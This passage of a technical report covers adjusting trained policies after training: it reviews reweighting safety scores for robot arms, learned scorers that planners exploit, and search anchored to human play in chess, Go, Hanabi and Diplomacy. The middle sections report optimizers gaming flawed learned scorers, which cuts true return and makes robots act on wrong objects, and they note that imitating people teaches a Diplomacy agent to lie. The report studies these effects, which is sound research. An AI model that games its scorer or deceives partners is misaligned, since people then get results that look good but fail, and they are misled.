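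Recalibration, based on SLOP, changes how much the safety and progress scores count. The researchers fitted one pair of weights for each planted error by checking saved candidates in the accurate simulator. For the hardest human-safety tasks with over-response, it worked well. At N = 75, 43 of 50 runs ended in safe completion, compared with 34 under soft selection with the original weights, and violations fell from 6 runs to 2. The results across the wider set of tasks were mixed:

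| Planted error | Safe completion, original → fitted weights (%) | Violations, original → fitted weights (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Over-response | 52.3 → 53.9 | 5.4 → 4.4 |
| Under-response | 54.2 → 48.8 | 3.2 → 5.1 |
| Position noise | 45.5 → 47.7 | 8.5 → 9.2 |

For the first two errors, the fit used only three tasks, which may have been too few to represent the other 57 used in the evaluation. For position noise, the fit used the same 60 tasks as the evaluation, which should have helped, but violations still rose. The fitted safety weight was zero, presumably because the noise made the safety predictions nearly useless. The edited arm therefore ignored safety, which is a reasonable way to maximise the average score but a poor way to reduce violations. The fitted weights also changed how sharply the program favoured high scores, so the comparison doesn't isolate the balance between safety and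 progress.

Both HedgeTune and recalibration require true scores for a sample of candidates. An owner with an accurate simulator could use it as the scorer, unless it is too slow to run at every decision.

### From planted errors to real ones

A planted error makes cause and effect unusually clear. In the robot-arm study, the policy, tasks and physics stayed the same, so differences larger than chance must come from the scorer. The researchers could also check whether a movement that looked safe was unsafe, which would be hard with a real robot.

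The planted errors can't show how large real errors are or what form they take. The position noise may be harsher than a real camera error. If a camera misjudges where a cup is, all 75 candidates share that mistake, and a mistake that changes every score equally doesn't change their order. The planted noise was different for each candidate, so the program could pick whichever one benefited most. The experiment may also be too easy in other ways. *LIBERO-Safety* warns that its simulation doesn't fully capture contact between real objects, hardware delays or unpredictable human behaviour, so even the "perfect" scorer would make mistakes on a real robot.

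Measuring those mistakes is difficult. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, surveyed about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour and found that judgments that take less time and fewer resources generally reveal less about whether the robot did the task well. An edit that rates dozens of candidates several times a second has to rely on these less informative judgments.

Learned scorers have errors that nobody planted, and these can be worse. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) trained scorers on preferences between recorded robot movements, then used them in the same kind of planner that edited the racing agent GT Sophy. The planner had an accurate simulator, so all the errors came from the scorer. Searching harder for high scores reduced true return by up to 76%. In a drawer-opening task, the scorer learned from 300 comparisons made by one of the researchers,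 whose judgments matched the true ranking in 97.6% of the pairs they could decide. The planner's starting policy opened the drawer in all ten runs, but the planner never opened it in 20 runs with the stronger search settings. In a best-of-N test with a scorer trained on 500 artificial comparisons, selection did worse than a single noisy action from N = 16 onward.

*CriticHack* (2026) trained robot policies against learned visual scorers rather than adjusting them after training. According to Khattar and colleagues, it found that this training could make robots act on the wrong object more often, because the scorer rated some of those failures above real successes. Unlike position noise, which favours a different candidate each time, this kind of error always favours the same wrong behaviour.

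Bakshi and Bose suggest measuring a scorer's errors on the candidates it will have to choose between, instead of on held-out recordings. They prove that if the errors vary more across those candidates than the scores do, no selection rule can guarantee an improvement. When the errors vary less, the safest rule uses the same straight-line weights as Huang and colleagues' method, with a strength that depends on the size of the errors. Setting that strength took 100 ranked pairs of the planner's own candidates. On the drawer task and a plate-sliding task, the rule kept 86–94% of the original policy's return, which is slightly worse than leaving the policy alone but much better than failing to open the drawer. The rule also can't detect a mistake that the scorer shares with the person who ranks the pairs.

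## Tests with human players

Bakshi and Bose kept a robot policy close to its original behavior to protect it from a faulty scorer. Researchers who build game-playing programs use the same restraint to keep a strong program close to how people play. They start with a policy that imitates people, use a search program to look for better moves, and limit how far the resulting policy can depart from human habit. They then compare that policy's choices with recorded human moves or have it play with people.

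### Search anchored to human habit

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, tried this in chess, Go, the cooperative card game Hanabi and the board game Diplomacy. In each game, the anchor π is a network trained to predict human moves and then kept fixed. A search program estimates the value Q of each move by looking ahead.

In Diplomacy seven players move at the same time, so the value of a move depends on what the others do. The program simulates each turn over many rounds. In every round, each simulated player picks move a with a probability proportional to

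exp{[Q(a) + λ ln π(a)] / (κ + λ)}.

Q(a) is the average value of the move against the other players' choices in earlier rounds. The number κ shrinks toward zero over the rounds, which leaves π(a) e^(Q(a)/λ). This is the score formula with λ in place of β, so w = 1/(1 + λ). The program's final policy is the average over all rounds.

The effect of a given λ depends on the scale of the game's scores. Values in Diplomacy run from 0 to 1, so λ = 0.1 (w = 0.91) keeps the program close to human play. Hanabi scores run up to 25 points, so the program needs λ = 10 (w = 0.09) to stay similarly close.

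For chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which examines one line of play after another. At each position it follows the move with the highest value of

Q(a) + c π(a) √N / (n(a) + 1),

where N is the number of visits to the position so far and n(a) is the number that continued with move a. Moves that people often play get a bonus, which shrinks as the search examines them. A large c keeps the search near human habit. Earlier theoretical work had shown that this procedure approximately maximises value minus a KL penalty, although the penalty has its arguments in the opposite order from the score formula's.

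### Strength and human moves, game by game

An edit that pulls a policy away from human imitation might be expected to predict people less well. In chess and Go, a moderate edit predicted them better:

| Game | Setting | Human moves predicted (%) | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, players rated 1900–1999 | Imitation alone | 53.2 | – |
| | Search, c = 2 | 54.3 | wins 88.0% against the imitation |
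| | Search, c = 0.5 | 52.4 | wins 94.4% |
| Go, professionals | Imitation alone | 57.8 | – |
| | Search, c = 2 | 58.5 | wins 87.6% against the imitation |
| | Search, c = 0.5 | 57.1 | wins 96.4% |
| Hanabi | Imitation alone | 63.6 | 8.8 points |
| | Search, λ = 2 | 62.4 | 21.6 points |
| | Search, no anchor | 25.3 | 20.2 points |

The likely reason is that good players also look ahead, which an imitation network does poorly. In chess, search improved predictions of 1100-rated players' moves by only 0.2 percentage points, compared with 1.1 points for 1900-rated players' moves.

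The Hanabi scores come from programs playing with copies of themselves and overstate the benefit of search. The imitation policy scored 8.8 when it sampled its moves at random, because it sometimes picked a terrible one. When it always took its most probable move, it scored 19.7, and search with λ = 10 raised that to 22.0.

In Diplomacy, the program played against six copies of the imitation, so an equal share of the score would be 14.3%. With λ = 0.1, it predicted human moves about as well as the imitation did and scored 21.1%. With λ = 0.001, it scored 52.7%, compared with 46.5% for the same search with no anchor, and predicted human moves better than that search did. The slight pull toward human play made the program stronger against these opponents, but they were copies of the anchor itself, so the program had an unusually accurate model of them. In mixed pools of other programs, the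 advantage was about one percentage point, which could be chance.

These accuracy figures measure how often the program's first choice matches a recorded human move. They don't show how well a person could anticipate the program, because nobody asked people to guess its next move. Jacob and colleagues also didn't have the program play against people.

### Partners and opponents

Human habit matters more when other people have to cooperate. Suppose warehouse robots trained only with one another learn to pass on the left, with a value of 1.00 for left and 0.98 for right, but people pass on the right 95% of the time. A robot that maximises its learned values will block nearly everyone it meets, because those values are wrong for encounters with people. Using the imitation as an anchor with λ = 0.1 corrects for this. The odds of passing on the right become 19 × e^(−0.2), so the robot does so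 94% of the time.

In a two-player contest where one side's gain is the other's loss, the program has no partner who needs to understand it, and an opponent can exploit its habits. If people play rock half the time in rock-paper-scissors and split the rest evenly, a program that copies them loses an average of a quarter of a point per game to someone who always plays paper, while a program that picks each move with equal probability breaks even on average.

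Jacob and colleagues prove a limit on this loss. If both players use their method, neither can gain more than λ ln(1/m) by switching to another strategy, where m is the smallest probability that the anchor gives any move. For m = 0.001, the limit is 0.07 at λ = 0.01 and 0.69 at λ = 0.1. The chess and Go results fit this, since the version with the weakest pull toward human play won the most games.

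### Diplomacy without messages

Diplomacy combines competition and cooperation. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, but a player can rarely advance without another's support. In the "no-press" version, players can't send messages, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, held a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. Two versions of the new agent, Diplodocus, played 50 games each. So did BRBot, which had trained to respond well to an imitation of people, and DORA, which had learned by playing itself without human data. The ranking covers the 43 participants with at least five games:

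| Player | Rank | Average score (%), ± one standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27 ± 4 |
| Highest-ranked person | 2 | 25 ± 6 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26 ± 4 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23 ± 4 |
| DORA | 32 | 13 ± 3 |

Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the margins of error are too large to conclude that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or even clearly better than BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is more convincing. DORA's method had produced superhuman play in a two-player version of Diplomacy, so its weakness here probably came from not understanding the other players. One expert who reviewed its games wrote that it did not account for human vindictiveness.

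This is only weak evidence for post-hoc edits, because Diplodocus used the human anchor in both training and play. During training, the anchor kept play closer to human habit in the games from which the agent learned its values and policy. At play time, the program sampled up to 30 likely actions per player from the trained policy and ran the search described above. It modeled the other players as following human habit to varying degrees, with λ between 0.0001 and 0.1. After the first turn, it chose its own action with λ = 0.0001, which left that choice almost free of the anchor. At that setting, it would give up at most 0.07 percentage points of expected score to avoid an action that people take a thousand times less often than the alternative.

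A separate comparison suggests that the advantage came mainly from training. When several agents used the same search during play, those trained without the human anchor did far worse against six human-like programs.

Three expert players also reviewed games without knowing which agent was which. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as both the strongest agent and the one they would most like to cooperate with, but they disagreed about which version. One called Diplodocus-Low "exceptional" and another called it "very weak". The expert who called it exceptional liked working with it partly because its reasons for changing alliances were predictable, but added that an opponent could exploit that predictability.

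### Cicero

In the full game of Diplomacy, players negotiate in private messages before each turn. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes an agent called Cicero that played 40 games against 82 people in an online league from August to October 2022. It sent 5,277 messages and ranked second among the 19 participants who played five or more games. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

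Cicero's average score was 25.8%, which the researchers describe as more than double its opponents' average of 12.4%. The seven scores in a game add up to 100%, so the opponents' average follows from Cicero's. Cicero's score was about 1.8 times an equal share of 14.3%.

Training supplied its language model and an estimate of each position's value, which it had learned in games anchored to human play. When it played, Cicero predicted the other players' actions and then chose the action with the highest value of

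expected value + λ ln π(a), with λ = 0.003 (w = 0.997).

This is the part applied after training. The anchor π predicts what a person would do after the same conversation, so the second term also favours actions that fit the messages Cicero has sent. If people would take one action half the time and another 1% of the time, Cicero takes the rarer one only when its expected score is more than about 1.2 percentage points higher. Only the complete system played in the league, so the results don't show how much this term contributed.

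Filters also served as safeguards during play, discarding messages that looked like nonsense, contradicted the planned action or gave away too much. In a small test, they caught 83% of nonsensical messages, but some mistakes still reached the other players.

The league score measures control of the map, so a win through a broken promise counts as much as a win through cooperation. Keeping the policy close to human play would not prevent broken promises, because people often lie in Diplomacy and a policy that imitates them learns to lie too. Bakhtin and colleagues instead made Cicero "largely honest" by tying each message to the action it planned to take and by labelling the training messages with a model that had learned from apparently truthful exchanges. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) later confirmed that Cicero wins most of its games but concluded that it had not mastered communication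 and persuasion. The paper lists consistency between words and actions as one requirement for mastery.

The researchers didn't tell opponents in any particular game that one player was a program until after the study, so the league can't show whether people would have trusted Cicero as much if they had known.

### Hanabi with human partners

Hanabi is a purely cooperative card game in which two players see each other's cards but not their own, and exchange a limited number of hints to play cards in the right order. A perfect game scores 25, and three wrong plays reduce the score to zero. Success depends on shared conventions about what a hint means.

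Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, built an agent in three steps. First, they improved an imitation of human players with anchored search. Second, they used reinforcement learning, with a penalty for unusual moves, to train a policy that plays well with the improved imitation. The third step, which happens only at play time, is a search that reweights the trained policy using the score formula with λ = 2 (w = 0.33).

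This third step edits a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and it mainly prevents disasters. A move that the search expects to lose 0.2 points keeps 90% of its weight relative to a move expected to lose none, while one expected to lose 10 points keeps less than 1%. Hu and colleagues added the step because human partners lead the agent into situations that never came up in training.

They recruited 56 players of mixed ability, who each played one game with a human expert, one with the new agent and one with a baseline trained to cooperate with a plain imitation of people. Nobody knew who their partner was:

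| Partner | Score with all 56 players | Score with the 14 experts among them |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 14.5 ± 1.5 | 23.1 ± 0.6 |
| Baseline agent | 16.7 ± 1.3 | 16.9 ± 2.4 |
| New agent | 17.2 ± 1.3 | 19.3 ± 2.1 |

Both agents did somewhat better than human experts when paired with strangers of mixed ability. But pairs of experts did much better than any pair that included a program, probably because experts share a few well-known sets of conventions.

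In a second experiment, experts alternated between the two agents for about 110 games with each. The new agent averaged 22.2 points and the baseline 21.2, and 32% of the new agent's games were perfect, compared with 23% of the baseline's. Neither difference reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.097 and 0.058). The baseline lacked all three steps, and the researchers couldn't run enough games to test the steps separately, so the play-time edit may have contributed a lot or very little.

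More recent work on Hanabi also supports keeping a policy close to human play, but again through training. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), a policy that only imitated human play scored 18.9 when paired with programs that stood in for human partners. A policy that started from the same imitation, but was then trained without a penalty for departing from human play, scored only 6.9 with the same programs.

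### Human-likeness as the goal

Playing like a person can be the goal for a chess opponent or a teaching tool. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) tested whether a program called Allie could match the strength of whoever it played. Allie's networks learned from human games, and during play it searches longer in positions where it predicts that a person would think longer. In games with people, its average error was 49 points on the Elo scale used for chess ratings, and its largest error for any skill group was 95. Those errors correspond to expected scores of about 57% and 63% for the stronger side, compared with 50% at every skill level for a perfectly matched opponent. This adaptive search matched people's strength better than a standard search did.

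*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) edits a frozen policy that predicts human chess moves. A strong chess engine rates the policy's 16 most likely moves, and a small trained network uses those ratings to adjust the moves' probabilities. The edit reduced prediction error by less than 1% for players rated below 2800, whom the frozen policy already predicts well, and by 22% for players rated above 3000. In fast games at that higher level, the share of moves predicted correctly rose from 60.1% to 66.1%.

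Carlson trained versions with and without the engine's ratings on the same data to find out where the gain came from. The ratings helped most when the frozen policy's top-ranked move was a tactical mistake that the player had avoided. In Go, search helped predict the moves of professionals but not amateurs. The method was tested only on recorded games, so it is still unclear whether people would find it a more natural opponent.

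### Human style in released software

At least one published program lets ordinary users adjust a trained policy without retraining it. KataGo is an open-source Go engine that learned by playing itself. In July 2024 its developers released a second network, trained to predict the moves of people of different ranks and periods. KataGo's *Extra Networks* page offers it for experiments with more human-like play. Users load it alongside the normal network, as the forum announcement *KataGo v1.15.x* explains, so leaving it out restores the original engine.

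KataGo's release notes, *New Human-like Play and Analysis + more bugfixes*, include a ready-made configuration for very strong, "possibly mildly-superhuman" play with some human style. A Go game on Steam has added a human-trained KataGo opponent, according to patch notes on SteamDB, though this may be the imitation network alone, with no search to adjust its policy. The literature search for this report found no published figures on how either release affects the people who play against it.
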